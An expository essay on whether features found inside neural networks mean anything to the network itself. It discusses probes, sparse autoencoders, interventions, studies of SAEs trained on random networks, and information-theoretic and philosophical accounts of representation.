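# Whether Features Inside a Neural Network Mean Anything to the Network Itself

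## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, but nobody specifies what should happen between input and output. Interpretability researchers study what happens there by looking for internal states that correlate with something a person can name, such as a curve in an image or the language of a sentence. They call these states features. Philosophers of mind and neuroscientists have long argued about what makes a pattern of activity in a brain a representation of something, and for whom. Asking whether a feature means anything to the network itself extends that argument to machines.

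An example helps distinguish the possible answers. Suppose a network sorts photographs by what they show, and one of its hidden units (units between input and output), H, is either on or off. A researcher runs it on 100 pictures of horses and 100 of other things. H is on for 90 of the horse pictures and 10 of the others, so she labels H "horse" in her notes.

Her claim could mean several things, and the counts are the same whichever she means. At the least, she is claiming that H and horses went together in these 200 pictures, which is plainly true. She may also mean that someone who sees only H can make a good guess at whether the picture shows a horse, and the counts are enough to work out how much H would help. She may mean that later layers rely on H when the network outputs "horse". Her counts don't test this, because she only observed H and changed nothing in the network. She may mean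 that H stands for horses, which would make the 10 other pictures mistakes. But if those pictures show brown cows and H stands for large brown animals, they are not mistakes. Or she may mean that H means "horse" to the network, roughly as the word means something to her.

Researchers label real units this way. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a network trained to classify scenes. For each unit, the method takes the area of an image where the unit is active and the area that shows a given object, then divides their overlap by the total area the two cover. Unit 150 scored 9.0% for airplanes, above the 4% cut-off, so it counted as an airplane detector. Among the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, the method found matches for 51 object classes, although the network was trained without object labels.

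The value of such a label depends on the test used to assign it. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) examined a unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Of the 60 pictures that activated the unit most strongly, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, which made it a butterfly detector by a standard then in use. But 72 of the collection's 1,241 Monarch pictures did not activate the unit at all. When Gale and colleagues lowered the activation threshold to the point that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the pictures above it showed something other than Monarchs.

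H would do no better under the same conditions. Horses make up half of the researcher's 200 pictures. If they made up one picture in a thousand and H responded at the same rates as before, then among 100,000 pictures it would be on for 90 horses and 9,990 other things. Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They interpret the AlexNet unit as responding to some unknown property that is more common in Monarch pictures than in others.

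### Activations, directions and superposition

In most networks, each unit takes a numerical value for each input, called its activation, rather than being simply on or off. A layer with *d* units yields a list of *d* numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space of *d* dimensions, the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the units. To measure how strongly a list of activations *h* lies along a direction *φ*, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. With *φ* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (3, 1), the result is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. A single unit is the special case where *φ* has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. Other directions can combine several units, so a network might have a direction for horses without having a horse unit.

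Researchers turned to directions because many single units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer. If the 10 other pictures that switch H on all showed violins, H would be a candidate for a polysemantic unit. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer encodes many more features than it has dimensions. A layer with two units can have only two directions at right angles. It can fit three directions at 120 degrees to one another, but then an activation of strength 1 along any of them also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular, and this interference stays small as long as few features are active at once.

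The idea has been fruitful, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that it is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic units do not prove it, since they can arise even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. Barez and colleagues also find good evidence that some concepts correspond to directions, but counterexamples to the claim that all of them do.

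### Finding features and testing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train, separately from the network, to predict a variable from activations. For horses, they would record the activations of H's whole layer on a few thousand labelled pictures, fit a weighted sum that separates horses from everything else, and score it on new pictures. A high score shows that a probe of this kind can decode "horse" from the layer. But because the researchers chose the variable and the probe sits outside the network, the score doesn't show that any part of the network uses that information.

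Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the original one from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In the version that Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, set out, an encoder turns an activation *x* into a longer list *z* in which most entries are zero, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *x̂*. Training minimises

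‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, so it penalises the use of many entries at once. *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. After training, a person or another model names an entry by looking at the inputs on which it is active, much as the researcher did with H.

That formula does not refer to what the original network does with *x*, so it matters that the decomposition is not unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that different SAEs can divide the same activity differently. *Position* (2026) lists unstated assumptions behind causal claims in the field, including the assumption that an SAE recovers the network's true features "rather than an arbitrary rotation". An SAE entry is best regarded as a candidate that still needs testing.

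The tests are interventions, in which researchers change an internal state while the network runs and see what happens to the output. In ablation, they remove the state's normal contribution by setting the state to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the network's score for "horse" drops when they hold H at zero, H was contributing to that score.

Activation patching copies a state from a network's run on one input into its run on another. Cirillo and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one early module with that module's output for a vacuum cleaner. The raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. The swap carried over everything in the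 module's output that distinguished the two recordings, so it shows that the difference passes through this module but doesn't isolate any one feature.

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations and look for a matching change in behaviour. Steering with one well-known direction makes a language model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that this direction is how the model represents refusal, since other structures may also represent it.

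Interventions support two kinds of causal claim. A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if the set reproduces the behaviour when researchers replace all other activations with those from a different run. Either result holds only for the inputs tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes this limit when it describes these tools as testing an internal variable's role "on a specified distribution".

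### Vehicle and content

In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Iwan Williams (2024) collected passages from two founding papers of the field and found that both use the word "feature" in two incompatible ways. In some sentences, features are parts of the network, such as curve detectors in an early layer, connected to other features by weights. In others, they are properties of the picture that the network detects, such as a dog's snout or the colour red, and so are outside the network.

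Williams borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's *vehicle*, the internal item that does the representing, and its *content*, which is what that item represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the invented example, H is the vehicle and "horse" is the content the researcher proposes for it.

Researchers still use "feature" in both of the senses he identified. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that they apply the word to neurons, directions and parts of circuits, all of which are vehicles. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it for the content, defining a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. It is clearer to keep "feature" for the vehicle, meaning a unit or direction that responds to some nameable property, and to call the property its content.

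Distinguishing content from vehicle separates two research questions. The first is which contents a network represents, whether horses or merely brown shapes with four legs. The second is which vehicles carry those contents, whether single units, directions, or something more complicated. H's researcher has found a vehicle and is guessing at its content. Someone who knows from a network's behaviour that it can tell horses from cows knows something about the content but has yet to find the vehicle.

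The distinction leaves open what gives a vehicle its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate pattern of activation a "representation", while philosophers usually reserve the word for internal components whose function is to encode information about something and so to drive appropriate behaviour. The philosophers' usage is stricter and requires an account of where functions come from.

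An early and influential suggestion within interpretability also goes beyond correlation. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares activations with the variables of a computer program. A reader learns very little from a line such as `y = x + 5` until she knows what *x* and *y* are, which depends on how the rest of the program uses them. Someone who reverse-engineers a program without its variable names has to work out what the variables mean from how they are used.

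Olah says in the same note that "feature" is hard to define. Limiting features to properties that people can articulate would exclude anything a network might track for which people have no concept, but if any function of the input counts, an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". He leans towards defining features as whatever independent units a representation breaks down into, and grants that this is fuzzy. In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space whose activity both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By that definition, H is only a candidate feature until an intervention shows that it is causally relevant.

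### Four aspects of representation

These disagreements are partly about which property of an internal state matters. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes four properties. An internal state may carry information, that information may be useful, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it.

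A state carries information about something when the two are statistically dependent, as H and horses are. Whether that information is useful depends on the goal. Baker and colleagues imagine a rat looking for food in a maze. A detailed record of the walls' texture doesn't help the rat find food, but it becomes useful if the rat tries to climb out. Similarly, H is useful for naming animals but nearly useless for judging a picture's brightness.

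Format is how much processing it takes to extract the information. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify the object in view, and that information matters for almost anything an animal does, but a simple decoder cannot extract it until the visual system has processed the signals much further. H is easy to read, since a unit in the next layer could do it with a single weight. Whether the network actually uses the information is a separate question. If every weight leading out of H were zero, H would still be informative, useful in principle and easy to read, but it would have no effect on the rest of the network.

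Baker and colleagues build three levels of thinking about representation from these aspects. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it. At Level 2, the information must also be useful, or in a usable format, so that it could contribute to what the system does. At Level 3, the state actually has a causal role in later processing or behaviour.

The authors do not rank the numbered levels, and they deny that each contains the one before. Claiming that a state is used generally takes more evidence than claiming that it correlates with something, because someone has to find out what the state does. That does not make Level 3 the right concept for every purpose. One of their examples is a person who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone. The stored pattern has little effect on how she responds to speakers of the language, so Level 3 tends not to cover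 it, although it may matter a great deal once she starts to learn the language. Level 2 can also cover imagined routes through a maze that an animal has never taken, which carry no information about its present surroundings.

At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. Some thought at a higher level than they published at, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was informal, but it fits a familiar pattern in which researchers measure a correlation and describe it as a "representation", which suggests something more.

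### Who the system is, and what "for" means

Useful information must be useful to something. Philosophers often call that something the consumer of a representation, and a more general word for whatever responds to a signal is its receiver. Baker and colleagues use a deliberately modest definition, in which the user is whatever process or entity takes the state as input and performs the task in question. The user may be a later layer of the network, the whole system, or somebody outside it. A scientist who reads H with a probe is also a receiver, as is a security system that uses a person's brain waves as a login signature, regardless of what those waves do in the brain.

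A state can be informative to a receiver outside the system. The claim that it means something *for the system* is stronger, and "for the system" has at least three senses that are easy to confuse.

It can mean that other parts of the network use the state. If later layers respond to H in a way that is appropriate to horses, then H has a receiver inside the network. Researchers can look for that response by intervening on H.

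A state can mean something to a system in the sense that it bears on the system's interests. This requires that things can go better or worse for the system, and that what the state is about affects how they go. The location of food clearly matters to a rat in this way. A classifier is a harder case because, although it performs a task, the goal may belong only to the people who built it. H's effect on the output does not show that the network has interests.

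It can also mean that the system can recognise the state and perhaps report it. Researchers now test this experimentally in language models. Barez and colleagues formulate the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that a model can, under suitable conditions, access internal variables that an outsider could not reliably recover from its behaviour. They judge that such access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

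One of these senses can apply where another does not. A person's blood pressure affects her interests whether or not she can detect it. A laptop can report its processor's temperature, but few people would say that it has a stake in the result. The later layers of an image classifier can use H even though the network can report only the class of a picture.

None of the three implies consciousness by itself. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can respond to things there. Baker and colleagues cite the condition as a case of visual representations that shape behaviour without being conscious, so use by the system's parts is not enough for consciousness. The laptop example shows the same for recognition, at least where recognition means no more than detection and report. Some philosophers hold that only a conscious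 being can have interests. On that view, evidence that a state contributes to a system's survival or success does not show that the system has interests, and consciousness has to be established separately. On a less demanding view, a bacterium has an interest in finding sugar, whether or not it is conscious. Baker and colleagues likewise say that a system could plausibly have representations at all three levels of their framework without having a mind or any genuine understanding of the world it represents.

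## Fit to carry information, or containing it

In 1925 the physiologist Edgar Adrian, working with Yngve Zotterman, tried to record the electrical activity of a single sensory nerve cell. They chose a nerve with only 15 to 25 fibres, from a frog's chest muscle. With all the fibres active, their instrument traced an erratic wave. They cut away strips of the muscle until what remained connected to only one fibre, and the trace settled into pulses of constant size and frequency. Adrian concluded that he was recording just one cell, because several cells were very unlikely to produce such a regular pattern together.

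Over the next few years Adrian and his collaborators found the same regularities in many kinds of nerve cell and in several animals. Above a certain threshold, the strength of the stimulus affects the frequency of the pulses but not their size. Under a constant stimulus the frequency falls, sometimes to zero, which physiologists call adaptation. In his 1928 book *The Basis of Sensation*, Adrian wrote about the "information" that a sense organ can transmit to the brain. According to *The Introduction of Information into Neurobiology* (Garson, 2003), this was the first use of the word for the content of a nerve impulse, twenty years before Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of communication.

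Adrian did not define the word. Garson reconstructs his concept as three conditions that a signal must meet to be an "information carrier":

- Quasi-discreteness: the signal forms a sequence of separate units with gaps between them. Adrian compared nerve impulses to a succession of dots in Morse code.
- Differential value: differences in the signal correlate strongly with differences in some feature of the stimulus that produces it.
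- Medium independence: many different physical mechanisms could produce the structure of the signal, such as the timing of its units.

An investigator who knew nothing about the frog's muscle could check for quasi-discreteness, or copy the timing of the pulses into an electrical circuit, but could not check for differential value, because it is a relation between the signal and the stimulus. Garson calls differential value the semantic condition, since for Adrian it allows a series of impulses to represent a stimulus. Quasi-discreteness limits what a fibre can send but does not explain what the impulses represent. Garson sees reason to leave it out of an account of semantic information, because many nerve cells signal to one another with graded voltages instead of separate pulses.

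Garson's "information carrier" is therefore more than a signal that could carry information. A signal has what may be called carrier adequacy if it has the right physical properties, such as states that a receiver can tell apart. Discrete, reproducible pulses are evidence of carrier adequacy, but differential value requires the signal to vary with something outside it.

Garson also asks how close Adrian's concept comes to semantic information. Several philosophers of biology had agreed in 2000 that a signal has information in this sense only if its link to its source is arbitrary. In the genetic code, for example, nothing in chemistry requires the triplet CAC to stand for the amino acid histidine. Garson argues that differential value already supplies this arbitrariness, so it need not be a separate condition. Suppose a touch of a certain strength makes a cell fire at some rate. If the touch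 continues unchanged, the rate drops, and a stronger touch may then restore it, so that the same rate goes with a different strength. An eardrum, by contrast, vibrates at the same frequency as the air for as long as the sound lasts. Garson's argument depends on Adrian's premise that a signal's differential value is the basis of what it represents. It does not show that every signal with differential value has a meaning.

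### What a capacity leaves open

Shannon's theory gave neuroscientists a way to measure how much information a signal could carry. Donald MacKay and Warren McCulloch used it in a 1952 paper, *The Limiting Information Capacity of a Neuronal Link*, to calculate the most that one nerve cell could transmit to another.

A much cruder calculation illustrates this quantity. Garson puts the maximum firing rate of a nerve cell at about 1,000 impulses a second. If a second is divided into 1,000 slots, each with or without an impulse, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 1,000, so the cell could transmit at most 1,000 bits a second with this code. A code that used finer differences in timing could transmit more. H, the hidden unit that its researcher labelled "horse", is either on or off for each picture, so it could convey at most one bit per picture, or 200 bits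 over her 200 pictures.

A link's capacity is the maximum amount of information it can carry, so it stays the same when the link is idle. It depends on how many different inputs can be reliably distinguished at the far end. It does not depend on what the signals are about, so a nerve fibre from the ear and one from the skin could have the same capacity. Philosophers have often made this point. Mann (2023), in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, quotes Fred Dretske's remark that communication theory ignores what specific information signals carry in order to describe how much they carry, and a similar remark by Daniel Dennett.

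Mann thinks many philosophers go too far when they conclude from this that communication theory is irrelevant to content. Engineers constantly describe signals as representing things, and they need to. Suppose a sender reports coin tosses with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After heads, tails, heads, it sends 101, and the receiver reconstructs the results. For Mann, 101 represents heads, tails, heads because the sender and receiver have the job of reproducing the results, and their shared code determines what the signal must correspond to for them to succeed.

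His example also shows why capacity alone does not determine what a signal represents. If the designers had chosen 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the same signal, 101, would have represented tails, heads, tails, and the capacity of the link would not have changed. Mann accepts that measures of correlation alone cannot distinguish representations from other things that correlate. In his account, the content comes from the code and the function of the two devices, neither of which can be determined from the string 101 alone.

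### The argument from shuffling

The lesson of these cases can be set out as an argument:

1. A signal's own properties can stay the same while its relation to the world changes.
2. Containing information about something is a relation of that kind.
3. So a signal's own properties, taken alone, establish its carrier adequacy and do not establish that it contains information about anything.

A signal's own properties are those someone could work out from a record of the signal alone, such as how many states it has, how often each occurs, and the order in which they occur.

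Premise 2 follows if carrying information means statistical dependence, because dependence needs two variables. It also follows from other definitions, such as the one in Burgin's *Foundations of Information Theory* (2008), which holds that information exists only for some receiver. His example is a book in Japanese, which contains no information for a person who cannot read the language but may contain a great deal for one who can. Burgin's definition relates the signal to its reader, while statistical dependence relates it to its source, but on either view the ink alone does not determine whether the book carries information.

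We can use H to prove premise 1. Its record for the 200 pictures is a sequence of 200 states, 100 on and 100 off. If we shuffle the pictures but leave the sequence unchanged, each state is paired with a randomly chosen picture. Every statistic of the sequence stays the same. H is still on half the time, its longest run of "on" is as long as before, and any pattern from one state to the next is still there.

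The correlation with horses does not survive. Let *x* be the number of horse pictures among the 100 that now have an "on" next to them. With 100 horses and 100 other pictures, the correlation coefficient comes to

(*x* − 50) / 50

In the original record *x* was 90, which gives a correlation of 0.8. After a random shuffle, each of the 100 places is as likely to get a horse as not, so *x* averages 50 and the expected correlation is 0. A single shuffle will seldom give exactly 0. The standard deviation of *x* is about 3.5, so the correlation is typically around 0.07 above or below 0. This sampling error shrinks as the record gets longer. A shuffle could restore the original 0.8 by luck only if *x* were more than 11 standard deviations from its average.

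Making the example physical addresses the objection that it only rearranges the researcher's notes and that H really did respond to horses. The researcher records H's states, shows the network the same pictures in a new order, and forces H to replay the recording while the network processes them. H now passes through the same states in the same order as before, but they have no systematic connection with the pictures being shown.

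The replayed sequence still matches the original list of pictures, and anyone who had that list could learn something from it. So the same states contain information about one series of pictures and none about another. Asking whether H "contains information" makes little sense without asking what the information is about.

Carrier adequacy still matters because a unit cannot contain information without it. If H were permanently on, for example, it could not distinguish a horse from anything else. Testing for carrier adequacy can therefore identify candidate units and rule out the rest.

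### Structure as evidence

The argument shows that a signal's structure does not guarantee content, but structure could still be good evidence of content. An archaeologist who finds a clay tablet with neat rows of recurring signs has reason to think that it is writing, even if nobody can read it. Similarly, if an SAE breaks a network's activations down into a few tidy entries at a time, this might be a sign that the network has concepts matching the entries.

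How good the evidence is depends on how often the same structure appears without the content. The ratio of two probabilities measures its strength:

P(structure | content) / P(structure | no content)

For the tablet, this ratio is large because weather and accident hardly ever produce neat rows of signs. But suppose 90% of networks with learned concepts yielded tidy SAE entries, and so did 85% of networks without learned concepts. The ratio would be about 1.06, and researchers could learn almost nothing from tidy entries about whether a network had learned concepts.

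Structure could easily appear in networks that have learned nothing. It could come from the input, since text has regularities, or from the architecture, which determines how activity in one layer spreads to the next. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* warns that this could lead researchers to find features of the activations, which help explain the activations' statistics, instead of features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

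*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a cautionary brain-imaging study. Neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people in social situations, and the standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper describes similar results in AI, where probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. For SAEs, an obvious alternative is that an untrained network would produce the same scores.

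### What the usual scores measure

Researchers judge SAEs by several scores. They can help sort these scores by shuffling the texts that go with a network's activations and the SAE's entries, while leaving the activations and entries unchanged.

Sparsity is the number of entries active at once, so it does not change. Nor does the quality of the reconstruction, which researchers often measure as explained variance:

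1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

A value of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the average activation. The fraction uses only the activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them, not the texts. Sparsity and reconstruction therefore describe the carrier.

Automated interpretability scores depend on the texts. In a typical procedure, a language model reads passages on which an entry was highly active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the entry. Shuffling the texts would reduce its accuracy to chance, so the score measures a relation between the entry and the network's inputs. The measure is imperfect because, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*,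 it is hard to separate how interpretable the entry is from how well the procedure generates and evaluates explanations.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

A direct test is to train SAEs on random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and convert each token into a list of numbers called its embedding.

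Heap and colleagues compared the ordinary trained models with three random versions. The first was the model before any training. In the second, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each part of the model. The third was the same as the second, except that it kept the trained embeddings. They also ran a control in which the model was fully trained but a token such as "horse" received a new random embedding each time it appeared.

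For their main experiments, they trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, with 64 times as many entries as the layer had dimensions and 32 of them active at once. They sampled 100 entries from each SAE and had a language model with 70 billion weights describe each one. They then gave the same model passages with certain tokens marked and asked it whether those tokens had activated the entry.

In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction results were broadly similar, with the random networks closer to the trained one than to the control. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. An earlier study by Anthropic researchers, which Heap and colleagues cite, had found that interpretability scores distinguished well between trained and random one-layer networks.

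The control, like the shuffle of H, breaks the link between tokens and activations. Interpretability scores collapsed there, which confirms that they measure a relation to inputs. The random networks keep the link, because a token's embedding, even if arbitrary, is the same at each occurrence, and the random weights process it the same way each time. The activations therefore contain information about the tokens, and an SAE can find entries that respond to them.

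One such entry comes from layer 20 of a model in which all the weights, including the embeddings, were random. It was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something. The entry does carry information about a token, but neither the examples nor the random weights support the concept in that description.

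Heap and colleagues suggest part of the reason random networks yield such tidy entries. Suppose an activation *x* is a mixture *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths of many properties, only a few of them present at a time, and *D* assigns each property a direction. If the next layer multiplies *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, the result, *WDz*, is still a mixture of the same few properties along new directions, whatever the weights are. In toy experiments, small random networks also made their inputs look sparser than they had been. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

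Critics replied that the scores were flawed. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant offered to bet that SAE features from random networks would be much worse than those from real language models. Another noted that each example of a random feature in the paper's appendix responded to a single token, which makes it easy to describe and so gives it a high score. The Anthropic researchers had seen many such features in their random one-layer network, along with others they could find no sensible interpretation for.

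Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, and some entries responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In random networks the spread tended to be lower, and the more tokens an entry responded to, the worse its description generally fitted. So learning does make a difference that the average score conceals. Heap and colleagues explicitly deny that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and they cite a study of chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks. Their experiment undermines the inference from a high average score to learned concepts, and on that point they and their critics largely agree.

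### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether an SAE's directions have to be learned. They began with artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by mixing about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with as many entries as there were true directions.

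When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions. One of the three came close to only 3. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well even when the directions it has learned are largely wrong.

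For real language models nobody has the true list, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had random parts. In the frozen-decoder version, the directions that entries stand for stay at their random starting values. In the frozen-encoder version, what stays random is the pattern that each entry looks for in the activations. The soft-frozen version lets each direction move, but only while its cosine with its starting value remains at least 0.8. (The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.)

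They scored the SAEs on two further tasks. In sparse probing, a classifier predicts a property of a text, such as its sentiment, from the single most useful entry. Guessing would score 0.5. In causal editing, they transfer entries from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The table gives average results for one kind of SAE, with 73,728 entries, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

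| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the random versions "match" fully trained SAEs. Their summary compares the trained SAE with different random versions on different tasks, and no single version in the table does equally well on all three measures. Over a wider set of 30 comparisons with frozen versions, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for sparse probing and in 20 for causal editing.

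The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction found by training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong alignment. However, when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, the causal editing score fell only to 0.681 and the sparse probing score to 0.637.

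Even with these corrections, the random versions score far higher than one would expect if high scores required the right directions. This is possible because the trained network's activations already contain information about sentiment or countries, and a large enough collection of arbitrary directions will include some that pick it up. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. If a new design clearly beat the random versions, they would count that as stronger evidence that it had found real features.

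A difference in scores is clear only if the scores are reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard collection of SAE tests, partly by rescoring the same SAE with different random seeds. Two of the tests performed so badly at their usual settings that Chanin advises against using them, and the others were noisier across seeds and worse at separating SAEs than researchers had assumed. One of the audit's controls shuffles the directions among a trained SAE's entries, so that each entry is active on exactly the same inputs as before but stands for the wrong direction in the network. A score that stayed the same after the shuffle could not be evidence that the SAE had matched its entries to the right directions.

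## Correlation with the world and information for an observer

When the researcher shuffled her pictures, the correlation between H and horses disappeared, although H's record stayed the same. A measure of that correlation must therefore depend on the pictures as well as H. The standard measure is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

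Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. Textbooks write it as *H*, so to avoid confusion with the unit H, let *U* stand for it:

*U*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

The sum runs over the values *X* can take, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of each. If *U*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *Y*, the mutual information is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *U*(*X*) − *U*(*X* | *Y*)

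Suppose someone draws one of the 200 pictures at random and asks the researcher whether it shows a horse. Half of them do, so her uncertainty is 1 bit. Then she learns that H is on. Of the 100 pictures with H on, 90 show horses, which leaves her with

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits

If H is off, 90 of the 100 pictures show something else, so the remaining uncertainty is again 0.47 bits. The average is therefore also 0.47 bits, and the mutual information between H and horses is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, a little over half of the most an on/off unit could convey.

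This figure depends on both H and the collection of pictures. If only one picture in a thousand showed a horse and H responded at the same rates as before, the initial uncertainty would be just 0.011 bits, and H would remove about 0.0025 bits of it.

Mutual information also doesn't fully determine what H represents. If H's two states were swapped, so that it was off for most horses, it would still carry 0.53 bits about horses. If every horse picture was taken outdoors and every other picture indoors, H would also carry 0.53 bits about being outdoors. Baker and colleagues give the biological example of some cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, which respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Their activity carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and an element of some texture. If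 carrying information about something is enough to represent it, these cells represent all three, and green leaves represent past sunshine because they carry information about it.

### Dretske's guarantee

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted a notion of information that could explain how people come to know things, and he thought this required more than correlation. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he defined a signal *r* as carrying the information that *s* is *F* if the probability that *s* is *F* is exactly 1 given *r* and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given the receiver's knowledge alone.

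H fails this test because the probability of a horse when H is on is 0.9. H therefore does not carry the information that the picture shows a horse, even for the 90 pictures that do show one. The researcher can make a good guess from H, but she can't learn from H alone that she is looking at a horse.

Dretske sets the standard this high partly because he thinks information should survive copying. If one signal carries the information that a second signal has occurred, and the second carries the information that there is a horse, then the first should also carry the information that there is a horse. A threshold of 0.9 would not guarantee this, because two links that each hold with probability 0.9 may give only 0.81 together. Any other threshold below 1 would have the same problem and would also be arbitrary.

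One worry is that almost nothing in a noisy world guarantees anything else. Dretske answers that some conditions count as a fixed part of the channel, and the signal doesn't have to rule out their failure. A voltmeter can carry information about a voltage if its wiring is sound, even though the needle alone doesn't show that it is. This makes the standard attainable, but whether a signal meets it depends on which possibilities count. H would have met it if the researcher had used only pictures of horses and trees, and H had never responded to trees.

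H may also pass Dretske's test for some other content. If all 10 of the other pictures that switch it on show brown cows, then within this collection H guarantees that the picture shows a large brown animal. Under Dretske's test, H would therefore carry the information "large brown animal" rather than "horse", whereas mutual information only measures how many bits H carries about each. The drawback of the test is that a signal can never carry false information, so Dretske later added an account of function to allow for error.

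### What a reader can extract

Dretske's definition includes what the receiver knows but, like mutual information, leaves out how hard the answer is to work out. Encryption shows how much this difficulty matters.

Suppose a sender encrypts a file with a million bits of entropy, using a publicly known method and a fresh random 128-bit key. Anyone with the key could recover the file from the encrypted version, so the only uncertainty left about the file comes from the key and is at most 128 bits. The mutual information between the file and its encrypted version is therefore at least 999,872 bits. An eavesdropper who sees the encrypted version has narrowed the file down from 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities to at most 2¹²⁸. She has nearly all the information in the file in Shannon's sense, but she can't make practical use of it if the encryption is good.

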